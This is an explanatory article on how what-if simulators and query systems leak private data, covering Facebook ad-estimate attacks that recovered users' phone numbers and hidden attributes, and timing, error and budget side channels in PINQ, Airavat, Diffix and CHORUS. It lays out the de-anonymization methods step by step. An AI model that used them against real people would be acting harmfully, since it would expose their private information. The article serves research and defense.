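# What-if simulators as oracles: how counterfactual queries leak real state or exhaust resources, and how access controls limit both

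## What is a what-if simulator, and what does its sandbox protect?

A what-if simulator is a program that starts from a copy of a real system's state and computes what would happen if something changed. Advertising platforms forecast how many people a campaign would reach before anyone buys it, and blockchain tools compute the result of a transaction without sending it. Engineers run trials on digital twins, which are models updated with data from a physical system. Some AI agents use language world models, which predict how an environment would respond to an action without executing it. Some of these systems are full simulators and others only answer hypothetical questions from stored data, but they all use facts about a real system to compute what would happen.

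The supposed change is the scenario, or counterfactual query, and the person or program that submits it is the asker. The simulator runs the scenario in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose effects cannot reach the real system, so an imaginary order or power failure does no damage. But the answer can reveal facts that the asker has no right to know. Each scenario also takes computing time and memory, and a single one that uses too much of either can slow or stop the service for everyone else.

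### One query, step by step

Let S stand for the real state, meaning the facts about the actual system that the simulator reads and that the owner may want to keep from the asker. Let q stand for the scenario. A query then runs as follows:

1. The simulator takes a snapshot of S.
2. It applies q to the snapshot, which overwrites some values and leaves the rest alone.
3. It runs its model on the altered snapshot.
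4. It returns the result to the asker. The result is f(S, q), a function of both the real state and the scenario.
5. It discards the copy.

Security engineers usually distinguish three properties that a system can lose: integrity (nobody changes the data without permission), confidentiality (nobody reads it without permission) and availability (the service keeps running for those who need it). The sandbox protects integrity, because the real system is the same after step 5 as it was before step 1, whatever happens to the copy in steps 2 and 3.

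Confidentiality depends on step 4, where information leaves the sandbox by design. If f(S, q) varies with a secret part of S, the asker learns something about that part, however strong the isolation. Availability depends on step 3, because the copy has no effect on the real data but runs on processors and memory that other askers also need. A denial of service is an attack that makes a service unusable for its other users. Isolation alone does not limit resource use, but an operator can guard against such an attack with a resource cap, which limits the time, memory, computation steps or tokens that one scenario may use.

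A simulator can leak real state through its answers without any code escaping the sandbox. The isolation works correctly on every query, so strengthening it would not prevent the leak. An escape, by contrast, exploits a flaw in the isolation, such as a bug that lets a program inside write to files outside, and engineers can fix that flaw.

### Ten questions to an imaginary warehouse

Suppose a warehouse keeps its stock secret. The number is somewhere from 0 to 1,023, and for an outsider every value is equally likely. The owner offers customers a simulator that returns yes if an imaginary order of k items would ship and no if it would not. An order ships when the stock is at least k. The real stock is 677, and a competitor starts in the middle of the range:

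| Imaginary order (k) | Answer | Stock levels still possible | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | yes | 512 to 1,023 | 512 |
| 768 | no | 512 to 767 | 256 |
| 640 | yes | 640 to 767 | 128 |
| 704 | no | 640 to 703 | 64 |
| 672 | yes | 672 to 703 | 32 |
| 688 | no | 672 to 687 | 16 |
| 680 | no | 672 to 679 | 8 |
| 676 | yes | 676 to 679 | 4 |
| 678 | no | 676 to 677 | 2 |
| 677 | yes | 677 | 1 |

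With each yes written as 1 and each no as 0, the answers form 1010100101, which is 677 in binary. The competitor now knows the exact stock, although the simulator never output that number, no goods moved and no record changed. In security, an oracle is any service whose answers can be combined in this way to work out a secret it never directly outputs.

The competitor chose each question based on the previous answer, which greatly reduced the number of questions needed. Someone who had to fix the list of orders in advance would need all 1,023, from 1 item to 1,023, to be sure of finding any possible stock level. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call a setting "interactive" when an analyst can adapt questions to earlier answers. They also state as a general law for databases that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy".

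The loss is usually measured in bits. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the idea that leakage is initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. He measures uncertainty by the asker's chance of naming the secret in a single guess. If that chance is p, the uncertainty is log₂(1/p) bits. Before the first question, the competitor's chance is 1 in 1,024, so the uncertainty is 10 bits. After one answer the chance is 1 in 512, which leaves 9 bits, and after ten answers the competitor is certain, which leaves 0 bits. Smith proves that if a program is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input) and all possible secrets are equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Ten yes/no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so together they leak 10 bits.

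Ten yes/no answers do not always reveal that much. If the competitor instead asks "would an order of k items empty the warehouse exactly?", each no rules out only one stock level, as a wrong password rules out only one password. Ten such questions divide the possibilities into eleven groups, so they leak log₂ 11, about 3.5 bits, and leave the competitor with roughly a 1% chance of guessing right. Smith raises this contrast as a difficulty for his own measure, because a single question of either kind leaks 1 bit, even though a series of the earlier kind finds the stock level far faster. An operator who vets questions one at a time could therefore approve ten that look harmless but together reveal the exact stock level.

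The choice of measure also matters. Most earlier work used Shannon entropy, but Smith objects that this is an average over all possible values and can hide a very bad case. His counterexample, scaled down to the warehouse, is a simulator that returns the exact stock when it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise returns one fixed message. By the Shannon measure this leaks about 1.4 of the 10 bits, yet the asker learns the exact stock one time in eight. A simulator that always returns the remainder when the stock is divided by 4 leaks 2 bits by the Shannon measure, which makes it look worse, but the asker then has only 1 chance in 256 of guessing the stock. Smith's measure puts the two leaks at about 7 bits and 2 bits, which reflects the danger of a single correct guess much better. For the halving search in the table, the two measures give the same result.

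### When the scenario sets the stock itself

Now the competitor asks, "Suppose the warehouse held 600 items. Would an order of 550 ship?" The answer is yes whether the real stock is 0, 677 or 1,023. Since only one output is possible, the answer reveals log₂ 1 = 0 bits about the real stock, and more questions of the same form would reveal nothing either.

The name for this property is noninterference: nothing an asker can observe changes when the secret changes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced it for computer systems with several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if the second group would see exactly the same outputs after someone deleted all the first group's commands from the history. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version for a single deterministic function.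 Let x be the secret input and z everything else. Then x does not interfere with the output of f if

f(x₀, z) = f(x₁, z) for every z and every pair of secrets x₀ and x₁.

A scenario can reveal only the parts of the real state that it leaves unchanged. Suppose a scenario replaces part A of the real state and leaves the rest, B, alone. After step 2, the snapshot holds the asker's own value a in place of A, and the model runs on a and B. The real A is not used in the calculation, so changing it cannot alter the answer.

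The rule works only if the scenario replaces the value, and many natural scenarios only adjust it. "Suppose another 100 items arrived" turns a stock of 677 into 777, and asking whether an order of k would then ship is the same as asking whether the real stock is at least k − 100. The replacement must also reach every copy of the value. If the model reads a "low stock" flag that the database computed from the real number last night, the real number still affects the answer. A warehouse that reorders when it runs low also has a delivery schedule that depends on its stock, so a scenario that sets the stock but keeps the real schedule can reveal the real stock.

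The rule also gives only an upper limit on what a scenario can reveal. A scenario with an order of 0 items uses the real stock level but reveals nothing about it, because such an order always ships. The Purdue slides illustrate this with a function that returns y + y when x is positive and 2 × y otherwise, so the output does not depend on x even though the program reads it.

A what-if simulator's answers have to depend on some of the real state. If the simulator satisfied noninterference for the whole real state, it would calculate only from numbers the asker typed in and would not need a snapshot of the real system. Smith gives two cases where some leakage is the purpose of the program. An election must publish the tally of secret votes, and a password checker must reject a wrong guess, which reveals that the guess is not the password. The owner of a simulator likewise has to decide which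 real facts its answers may depend on.

A sandbox cannot make or enforce that decision by watching what a scenario does. It can stop a forbidden action, such as a write to the real database, because the action occurs in a single run. Checking noninterference requires comparing runs with different secrets. When the simulator returns "yes" to an order of 512, nothing in that run is forbidden, but the answer leaks information about the stock because a smaller stock would have produced "no". Slides from Purdue University give this as the reason monitoring one execution cannot enforce noninterference. They suggest analyzing the program's source code instead, which doesn't help with outside code whose source is unavailable.

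### Limited leakage and the privacy budget

Between full secrecy and exact answers lies differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 conference paper, state it for a randomized program M and any two databases D and D′ that differ by one record. For every set T of possible outputs,

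Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 10%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. Exact answers fail the test at every value of ε unless they are always the same. For example, if each item in the warehouse is one record, the probability of "yes" to an order of 677 is 1 with 677 items in stock and 0 with 676, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore add random noise to numerical answers, in proportion to the most that one record can change the true result.

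The guarantee suits a database of patients better than a warehouse, because it hides whether any one record is present but weakens as more records differ. For n differing records, the factor becomes e^(nε). At ε = 0.1, the probability of some answer can differ by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, between two stock levels 100 items apart. The competitor could still learn whether the warehouse is nearly full or nearly empty, which may be all it wants. An owner could apply the definition to differences larger than one item, but would have to add correspondingly more noise.

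Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. If one answer has a privacy loss of ε₁ and the next has a loss of ε₂, their combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The privacy budget is the total loss a system may allow before it must stop answering. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) calculates the number of equal-loss queries allowed by dividing the budget by the loss per query and rounding down. A budget of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each. In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan assign the budget to the database rather than to each user, because users might pool their results. Once the budget is used up, nobody can get another answer from that database, including people who never asked a question.

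NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature, with users that include the Census Bureau and large technology firms. But it finds that a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to judge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's guidance on that problem.

### What the asker can do and see

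A claim about leakage means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and observe. Here the attacker is remote, can submit many scenarios, and can choose each one after seeing earlier results. The attacker sees the answers, how long each takes to arrive, and any error messages or refusals. This model closely follows that of Haeberlen and colleagues, who study software that answers outsiders' questions about a private database. Such software is simpler than a what-if simulator, but a remote attacker sees much the same things in both cases.

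Everything on that list except the answer is a possible side channel, which is anything observable, other than the answer, that depends on the secret. Running time can reveal a private fact even when the answer is always zero, and Dwork and Roth warn that refusing to answer can also disclose something. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that leaking even one bit is too much when that bit settles an embarrassing question about a named person.

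Stronger isolation does not necessarily close these channels. Confidential virtual machines use protected areas of a processor to shield the data of the programs inside them. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) notes that their guarantees do not cover side channels, which leaves the developers of each application to defend against them.

The threat model excludes an asker who can run other programs on the simulator's computer. Haeberlen and colleagues exclude this case because processor load, disk activity and cache contents give such an asker too many ways to observe a query.

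## How can the answer to an imaginary scenario reveal a real fact?

An advertiser on Facebook can describe an audience and get an estimate of how many people a campaign would reach. The estimate answers a hypothetical question, since the campaign never has to run, but Facebook computes it from real accounts. Researchers have used these estimates to work out people's phone numbers, and Facebook has changed the system several times in response.

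The system estimates how many accounts fit a description but does not simulate what would happen once the ads appeared. In the notation f(S, q), S is Facebook's user database, q is the proposed audience and the output is a rounded count.

### An audience of one person

In 2010 Facebook let advertisers target ads by combining conditions such as age, workplace, college and interests. It matched ads against everything in a user's profile, including details the user had hidden from other people. Korolova (2011), in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, showed that an advertiser could use this to learn the hidden details. She picked conditions that only one person met, ran several campaigns that were identical except for the value of one hidden attribute, and checked which of them Facebook displayed.

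One target was a friend who had made her birthday visible only to herself. She was the only person at her workplace from her college, so Korolova aimed five campaigns at women with that workplace and college, one for each age from 33 to 37. Facebook showed only the ad for 35-year-olds, and the friend was 35. Learning this cost a few cents. Korolova actually ran these campaigns and read the result from the performance reports that Facebook gives advertisers afterwards, not from the estimate.

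A week after Korolova reported the problem, Facebook began using its estimate of audience size as a check. If a proposed audience did not exceed about 20 people, the system advised the advertiser to choose a broader one. Korolova thought, though she did not test it, that a determined attacker could get around this by creating more than 20 fake accounts with the target's known attributes. The audience would then be large enough, and the attacker could ignore any views from the fake accounts.

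Other researchers later found that the minimum had not ended one-person targeting. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) describes reporting one method to Facebook and recommending that it raise the minimum for uploaded lists to between 500 and 1,000 people. In *Unique on Facebook* (2021), researchers aimed campaigns at three members of their own team using only random sets of each person's interests. A minimum audience size does not limit how many people in the audience the attacker already knows about.

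### How Facebook counted people

Facebook later added custom audiences, which let an advertiser upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers. Facebook matches the list to accounts without telling the advertiser which people matched. A shop can use this to advertise to its past customers.

*Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting*, by Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, studied the feature in early 2017 (PII means personally identifiable information) and describes an attack that needed only size estimates. Its introduction describes Korolova's attack as one on size estimates too, which does not match her own account. Facebook gave advertisers three figures: how many accounts matched a list, how many active users a campaign would reach, and how many people two lists had in common. Advertisers could also add lists together or exclude one from another. Facebook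 would not run ads to a list of fewer than 20 people, but advertisers could combine even a one-person list with larger ones.

The researchers first tested how Facebook disguised the figures, and the results suggested that it simply rounded them. They collected reach estimates for more than 58,000 combinations of audiences and never saw a number below 20. Up to 1,000, every estimate was a multiple of 10, and above that the steps grew to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. When they asked about the same audience 1,000 times in a row, they got the same number every time, so Facebook was not adding fresh random noise to each answer. As they added people to a list one at a time, the estimate stayed level and then jumped by 10.

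They then tested how Facebook treated two identifiers for the same person. They had email addresses and phone numbers for 100 friends and relatives, whom they split into two groups of 50. A list of the first group's email addresses had a size of 50. Adding the second group's phone numbers raised the size to 100, but adding the first group's own phone numbers instead left it at 50. Facebook had matched both identifiers to the same people and counted each person once. Advertisers would want duplicates removed, because counting customers twice overstates the audience. But removing them made the count depend on which phone number belonged to which email address, information that Facebook had and the advertiser might not.

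### Turning a rounded number into a yes or no

Rounding hides a change of one person at most audience sizes, but not where the reported number jumps. Venkatadri and colleagues call an audience right beside such a jump a threshold audience. In an example from their slides, a list of phone numbers has an estimated reach of 670. The estimate stays at 670 when the attacker adds one unrelated person, but becomes 680 when the attacker adds another. The list plus the first extra person is therefore a threshold audience.

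The attacker now replaces the second extra person with the victim's email address. If the estimate is 680, Facebook has counted someone new, so the victim's phone number is not on the list. If it is 670, the victim was already on the list under a phone number. The test works only if the email address belongs to an active user, which the attacker can check first by adding it to a threshold audience made up of other people.

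For the full attack the researchers used the figure for people in common, because it covered every account and not only active ones. Facebook gave that figure only for audiences of at least 1,000 people and rounded it to the nearest 5% of the smaller audience. The researchers overcame both limits by padding their lists with strangers from public voter records. In a simplified version, the first audience is the list of phone numbers plus 1,949 strangers. The second is the same 1,949 strangers, 50 other people and the victim's email address, which makes 2,000. Since 5% of 2,000 is 100, Facebook rounds the overlap to the nearest 100:

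| Is the victim's phone number on the list? | True overlap | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,949 | 1,900 |
| Yes | 1,950 | 2,000 |

Here one person changes the reported figure by 100. Coarser rounding makes a threshold harder to find, because the attacker may have to try more sizes of padding, but the threshold gives just as clear an answer once it is found. Some of the voter records matched no account, so the researchers uploaded up to 200 versions of the padding to find the right size.

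### From an email address to a phone number

To recover a whole phone number, the researchers sorted every possible number into lists by the digit at each position. One list held all numbers whose first digit is 2, another all numbers whose second digit is 7, and so on. If a person has one phone number on file, that number is on exactly one list for each position, so testing every list reveals it digit by digit.

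Ten unknown digits require 10 × 10 = 100 lists, with one test for each. An attacker who is sure that the victim has exactly one number can skip the last list for each position, which leaves at most 90 tests. If the attacker also moves to the next position after each yes, the average falls to 54.

Ten unknown digits allow 10¹⁰ combinations, which is log₂ 10¹⁰ = 33.2 bits of uncertainty. A yes/no answer leaks at most one bit, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than 34 tests. The digit lists need about three times as many because most of their answers are an unsurprising no. A method closer to the warehouse competitor's halving search would write each phone number in binary and make one list for each binary digit, containing the numbers where that digit is 1. It would need only 34 tests, but each list would be enormous:

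| How the attacker sorts the numbers | Tests | Numbers per list | Total uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each decimal digit | 100 | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| By each pair of decimal digits | 500 | 100 million | 50 billion |
| By each binary digit | 34 | up to 5 billion | about 165 billion |

Venkatadri and colleagues found that uploading the lists was by far the most demanding part of the attack. Each test was just a query, so an attacker has reason to use more tests than the minimum. The researchers suggest sorting by pairs of digits, partly because shorter lists would attract less attention. Extra tests also help with mistakes. If a victim has two phone numbers, the decimal lists give two positive results for some positions, which shows the attacker that there are two numbers. The 34 binary lists would mix them into one number that may belong to nobody.

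Finding a phone number with all ten digits unknown would still have been difficult in practice. The researchers' longest lists took more than four hours each to upload. At 20 million numbers in four hours, a list of a billion would take over a week, and the attacker would need 100 of them. But most attackers can guess the victim's country or area code. With a known US area code, seven digits remain, and the attacker needs only 70 lists of a million numbers each.

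### How well it worked

The researchers tried the attack on 22 friends and relatives, 14 from the Boston area and 8 from France. They made 70 lists for each of two Boston area codes, 140 in total. For France they made 82, because French mobile numbers have nine digits to find, the first of which is always 6 or 7. Uploading the French lists took a week. They could reuse each list for any number of victims in the same region.

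The researchers recovered the correct number for 11 of the 14 people in Boston and all 8 in France, taking under 20 minutes for each. Their estimates allow about an hour for each new victim, including the time to upload that person's email address. The three failures occurred because one person had never given Facebook a phone number and two had given more than one. The researchers later described a longer procedure for people with several numbers.

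A group of 22 acquaintances cannot show what share of all users was vulnerable. The group is better evidence that the method worked, because the researchers could check every answer and explain every failure from the data Facebook held.

The researchers also used threshold audiences to identify visitors to a website. A site owner can install a tracking pixel, code that adds visitors to a Facebook audience without revealing their names to the owner. To check for one person, the researchers brought that audience to a rounding threshold, excluded the person's email address and checked whether the estimated audience size fell. In a test with 40 volunteers, this method was right about all 20 who had not visited the site and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two had browser extensions that blocked the pixel. In a further test with 14 volunteers, the researchers recovered nine visitors' phone numbers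 from the audience in about an hour. The search did not use the volunteers' email addresses, though the researchers used them separately to check who was in the audience.

None of these attacks required an ad to run or the attacker to pay anything, and the victims had no way of noticing.

### Counting identifiers instead of people

The researchers proposed that Facebook stop recognizing when two different identifiers belong to the same person. Each uploaded record would count under only one identifier, chosen by a fixed order of priority. An email address in one record and a phone number in another would count as two, whether or not they had the same owner. The researchers proved that size estimates computed this way would satisfy noninterference for the link between identifiers, meaning that they would give an attacker who knows a person's email address no further information about which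 existing phone number belongs to that person.

The proposal would not hide whether an identifier belongs to any account. If someone's name were unique in the world, an attacker could upload it with each possible birth date in turn and see which combination matched.

Instead of adopting the proposal as written, Facebook told the researchers it would give no sizes for audiences built from more than one kind of identifier, or for combinations of such audiences. Weis explains the company's objection in *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*, a talk he gave after leaving Facebook. Advertisers need accurate numbers, Facebook had already had trouble over inflated video audiences, and counting people twice might lead to lawsuits. The objection is strongest for advertisers who combine sources, such as website visitors and a customer mailing list. It doesn't apply to a shop that uploads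 only email addresses, or one that puts each customer's email address and phone number in the same record, because each customer still counts once.

According to Weis, refusing mixed audiences was a stopgap, and even this narrow change led hundreds of customers to ask why their estimates had disappeared. The change stopped attackers from using an email address to find a phone number, because that attack needs both kinds of identifier in one count. Like the researchers' proposal, it did not hide whether an identifier was linked to an account.

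Facebook's withdrawal of reach estimates seems to have been broader than the rule for mixed identifiers. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reports that Facebook responded to the December 2017 disclosure by removing the estimates for campaigns that used customer data. PixelYourSite's *Facebook Audience Size NOT AVAILABLE (-1)*, a vendor's blog post, dates the start to December 22 and describes their absence to advertisers as just a technical problem. The estimates came back in March 2018.

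### Noise that an attacker could average away

By early 2018 Facebook was no longer using simple rounding. Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues worked out the new procedure in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*. Facebook rounded the true count to a multiple of 2, added noise drawn from a range of 20 values, and rounded the result to a multiple of 10. The uploaded list determined the noise, so uploading the same list again gave the same answer, and repeated queries could not average out the noise.

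The noise was exploitable because every entry affected it, including entries that matched nobody. The researchers created 50 small audiences, each containing one impossible phone number, and added them to the real list two at a time, which gave 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Each pair left the true count unchanged but produced different noise. Collecting all the estimates took up to 20 minutes.

The researchers then compared the estimates with and without the identifier being tested. At a threshold, one more active user raises the rounded count by 2, which shifts the range of 20 possible values by a tenth. The lowest reported value should therefore appear about 123 fewer times in 1,225 estimates. The researchers treated a drop of more than 90 as a match. In a small check, the method correctly found no match for invented identifiers and a match for all five of the researchers' own identifiers.

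Because of the noise, a reliable answer took about 1,225 queries instead of one. If Facebook had still given sizes for mixed identifiers, the 70 tests for a local phone number would have taken about a day at one query a second. The researchers instead used their method to show that Facebook let advertisers target people by phone numbers those people had provided only for security, such as for receiving login codes.

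Facebook received a report that an attacker could still check whether an email address or phone number had an account, but declined to treat this as a security flaw. It called the behavior "extremely low risk" if the attacker did not also learn which account it was. Weis takes it more seriously and calls it an information leak, because Facebook did not offer that check anywhere else.

### One attribute at a time

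In March 2018, soon after the estimates returned, the Northeastern University group reported a second flaw. Advertisers could narrow an uploaded list by attributes such as gender or interests. MarTech explains the attack with an example from Alan Mislove, one of the researchers. The attacker uploads a list that sits on a rounding threshold and adds the victim's email address. If the estimate rounds up when the attacker selects "female" and does not change for "male", the victim is a woman. The same test would work for each of about 1,200 attributes, roughly half of which came from outside data brokers.

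Refusing to estimate the size of audiences that mix identifier types could not stop this, because the attacker needs only one type. Within a week of the report, Facebook withdrew reach estimates for every campaign that used a custom audience. It said it had found no evidence of misuse, although MarTech doubted that Facebook could tell whether any had occurred.

Weis points out that this flaw was harder to repair than the earlier one because an attribute is a single bit that one successful test can reveal. Finding a phone number takes dozens of tests, so a limit on queries at least slows the attacker down. Facebook considered blocking only sensitive attributes, but it is hard to say which attributes are sensitive. In Weis's example, an interest in cancer charities is harmless while an interest in cancer therapies is not, and something harmless in the US could endanger a person's life elsewhere.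 While the suspension lasted, Facebook gave no such estimates, which closed the leak completely but also left advertisers without estimates for their own customer lists.

In 2019, more than a year after withdrawing the estimates, Facebook began gradually restoring them for randomly chosen advertisers. AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Reinstating Reach Estimates In Custom Audiences* lists three protections: more complex rounding, better detection of misuse, and limits on the number of audiences and API calls (queries sent by other programs) per account. Facebook had worked on the repair with the researchers who found the flaw.

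The limit on API calls directly restricts an averaging attack because each estimate requires one call. A limit on audiences is much weaker if advertisers can combine them. Facebook already allowed only 500 custom audiences per account when the researchers got 1,225 estimates by combining 50 small ones. Both limits apply per account, and Weis and the researchers agree that an attacker could spread the work over many accounts. AdExchanger does not give the size of either limit, so it is unclear how difficult an attack on the restored system would be. Weis did not know what the new protections were when he spoke a month after the restoration began.

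### How the estimates work now

In October 2021, Facebook renamed potential reach "estimated audience size" and replaced single numbers with ranges throughout its advertising API (Facebook, 2021). Its parent company, Meta, still gives a lower and an upper bound for each estimate, according to the developer reference *Ad Account Reachestimate* (updated April 2026), which also lists error codes for accounts that send too many queries. For some businesses, Meta returns −1 instead of an estimate for custom audiences. This protects user data from those businesses as long as the refusal depends on who is asking and not on who is in the audience.

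A range still has rounding thresholds. If Meta calculates the bounds from the exact count by a fixed rule, then at some counts, adding one person changes a bound. Enough noise could hide that change, but the reference does not explain how Meta calculates the bounds, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a threshold audience would still work.

Meta also tells advertisers when an audience is too small to use, through a status code listed in its *Custom Audience* developer reference. If Meta applies the minimum to the exact number of matches, an attacker could build a list with one match fewer than the minimum, add an email address and see whether the status changes. A change would show that the address has an account, even if Meta withheld every size estimate.

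## What can leak when the answer itself says nothing?

The Facebook attacks relied on what Facebook reported about an audience. An asker who can run their own code on the private data has more ways to extract facts, because the code can leak them through a side channel even if it always returns the same answer.

Haeberlen and colleagues showed in 2011 that information can leak even when the answer reveals nothing. They studied PINQ and Airavat, two research systems that let strangers run their own queries on a private database. Both compute statistics from the unchanged records, so neither is a full what-if simulator.

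A query in either system has two parts. The first, called a microquery, runs separately on each record and returns a value. The second combines those values, for example by adding them up. To provide differential privacy, the system then adds random noise to the result and deducts the query's privacy loss from a privacy budget.

### A query that always returns zero

Suppose the database holds film ratings, and an attacker wants to know whether John Doe has watched adult films. The attacker writes a microquery that returns 0 for every record, but first pauses for a second if the record belongs to John Doe and lists such a film. The total is always 0 plus noise. PINQ and Airavat would both classify this output as safe, because it does not depend on the database. But the answer arrives a second late if John Doe has watched such a film. The noise doesn't protect him, because the attacker ignores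 the total and looks only at the delay.

A simple time limit on each microquery would not stop this. The attacker can reverse the signal by making every record take exactly two milliseconds except John Doe's, which finishes immediately. A microquery can also use a lot of memory when it finds the target, forcing the system to clean up later and slowing the rest of the query.

The shared-state attack uses a global variable that every microquery can read and change. When a microquery finds the target, it sets the variable, and that microquery and all later ones return 1. If the target is record 31 of 10,000, the total is 9,970 instead of 0. The system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1, because it assumes that a record can affect only its own value.

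In the privacy budget attack, when the microquery encounters the target, it runs another query, which uses up part of the budget. The attacker then checks how much of the budget was used.

Haeberlen and colleagues got all three attacks to work on PINQ. Its developers had warned on the download page that the system was not secure enough for real use. They had also left a place in the software for a component that would remove such side effects from an asker's code, but they had not supplied the component.

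### Refusals and error messages

Before running a query, Airavat calculates how much of the privacy budget the query will use, so the budget attack fails. To prevent the shared-state attack, Airavat detects any microquery that tries to change a global variable, withholds the result of the whole query, and reports that the query is not differentially private. An attacker can therefore write a microquery that tries to change a global variable only when it finds John Doe's record. Whether Airavat returns a result then reveals whether his record is in the database.

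Systems that accept only a restricted query language can leak in a similar way. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (Boenisch, Munz and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on two such systems: Diffix, a commercial product, and CHORUS, which Uber had released as open-source software. Both take queries in SQL, the standard database language, and pass modified versions to an ordinary database.

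Their attack relies on a shortcut that most databases take. When a query lists several conditions that must all be true, the database stops checking a record as soon as one condition fails. The attacker asks for records that meet three conditions:

1. The social security number is the victim's.
2. The disease is the one the attacker suspects.
3. The square root of the person's age minus 1,000 equals 1.

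The third condition takes the square root of a negative number, which makes some databases stop with an error. The database evaluates it only if the first two conditions are true, so an error means the victim has the disease.

The privacy budget gave little protection. CHORUS let the asker use less of the budget on each query by accepting more noise in the answer. An attacker who wants only the error can accept any amount of noise, so the researchers could set each query to use one ten-millionth of the budget and send ten million queries. With a related timing attack, they recovered complete surnames from a test database, one letter at a time. They had built their own working system around Uber's code and chosen to pass database errors on to the asker, so the results may not apply to the version Uber used internally.

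Diffix also leaked through its progress reports. The reports listed how long each stage of a query had taken, but omitted the stage of reading in data when the database had found nothing, so users could tell that nobody matched the query. A simulator that shows a progress bar or a log of completed steps could leak in the same way if the steps depend on the real state.

Diffix's developers, who included some of the researchers, closed the error channel by rewriting queries so that an impossible calculation gives an empty value and the query continues. This works because the asker sees the same kind of reply whether or not a calculation fails.

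### Why a timeout is a yes or no answer

A time limit meant to stop microqueries that pause can itself leak information. If the system abandons the whole query when it runs too long, the asker sees that it did. An attacker can write a query that runs forever if John Doe's record meets the condition and finishes quickly otherwise, then infer from a timeout that the record meets it.

The same reasoning applies to any resource cap on a what-if simulator. Suppose the owner of the warehouse from the first section hides every answer and replies only "finished" or "limit exceeded". The competitor submits a scenario that loops forever if the stock is at least 512 and otherwise stops at once. The reply shows which half of the range contains the real stock, and the competitor can find the exact number with nine more scenarios.

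The asker doesn't need to be able to write loops. If the simulator fills an imaginary order by picking items one at a time, an order too large to ship might still take more steps when the stock is higher. The competitor could then look for an order whose simulation just exceeds the time cap. A cap on memory or tokens leaks for the same reason whenever the amount a scenario uses depends on the real state.

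A "limit exceeded" message with no other detail reveals at most one bit per scenario. Many systems also report how many resources a run used, to help people write more efficient code. By Smith's rule, a report with 1,000 possible values could leak up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is enough to reveal almost everything about the stock in a single scenario.

A cap reveals nothing about the real state if it depends only on the scenario and public facts. For instance, an owner can refuse any scenario with more than 1,000 written steps, because the simulator can count them before reading the real state. But a scenario with few written steps can still contain a loop that runs for a long time. The simulator therefore also needs a limit while the scenario is running, or one asker could occupy it indefinitely, and it must enforce that limit without letting the asker see when it applied.

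### A fixed time for every record

Haeberlen and colleagues built a query system called Fuzz that does this for statistical queries. The asker gives each microquery a time limit, T, and a default value. Fuzz then processes every record as follows:

1. It starts the microquery and a timer.
2. If the microquery finishes early, Fuzz waits until T before moving on.
3. If the microquery is still running shortly before T, Fuzz stops it, clears its memory and uses the default value as its result.

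Each record therefore takes time T whatever it contains, and the total time depends on the number of records, which Fuzz treats as public.

The default value stops the timing leak without creating one in the answer, because Fuzz already adds noise to the answer. Adding or removing John Doe's record affects only one microquery, and the noise is large enough to hide any value that microquery could return. The noise also hides the default, as long as it is one of those values. An honest asker can avoid defaults by testing the query on invented data and setting T about 10% above the longest time seen.

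Fuzz blocks the other attacks through its query language and advance checks. The language has no global variables, so one microquery cannot pass a message to another. Fuzz also calculates the privacy cost before the query runs, so the amount it deducts from the budget does not depend on the data.

A what-if simulator could not always copy this design. If it gives exact answers, a default value in the result may show the asker that a calculation ran past its time limit. Fuzz also depends on processing each record separately, while the parts of a simulated system usually affect one another. If a simulator replaced an overdue stock calculation with a default, the delivery schedule and every later order could change. The simulator's owner would need to know how far such a change could spread before deciding how much noise would hide it.

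### The test of Fuzz

The researchers wrote five hostile queries and ran each on two versions of a database, one that contained a target person and one that did not. The databases held 10,000 rows. Each query ran 100 times on each version, both under Fuzz and on an ordinary system without the protections. The table gives the median times:

| What the query does | Unprotected, target present | Unprotected, target absent | Fuzz, both cases |
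|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses when it finds the target | 1.621 s | 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Uses a lot of memory when it finds the target | 1.961 s | 0.317 s | 1.101 s |
| Repeatedly takes and releases memory | 1.567 s | 0.318 s | 1.101 s |
| Finishes early when it finds the target | 26.378 s | 26.384 s | 1.101 s |
| Pauses if a known person's income is above a threshold | 2.168 s | 0.897 s | 2.404 s |

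Without protection, four of the five attacks changed the running time by more than a second, enough for anyone to notice over the internet. The early-finish attack changed it by only 6 milliseconds, because finishing early on one record saves at most the time that record would have taken. To save a full second, the attacker would have to make each of the 10,000 records take a second, so the query would run for nearly three hours.

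Under Fuzz, the difference between the two versions was less than a microsecond in every case, too small for the researchers to measure reliably even on the machine itself. But they ran Fuzz on a dedicated computer, closed every other program and turned off features that vary the processor's speed. Timing would be much harder to control for a simulator on a shared cloud server.

### What padding does to capacity

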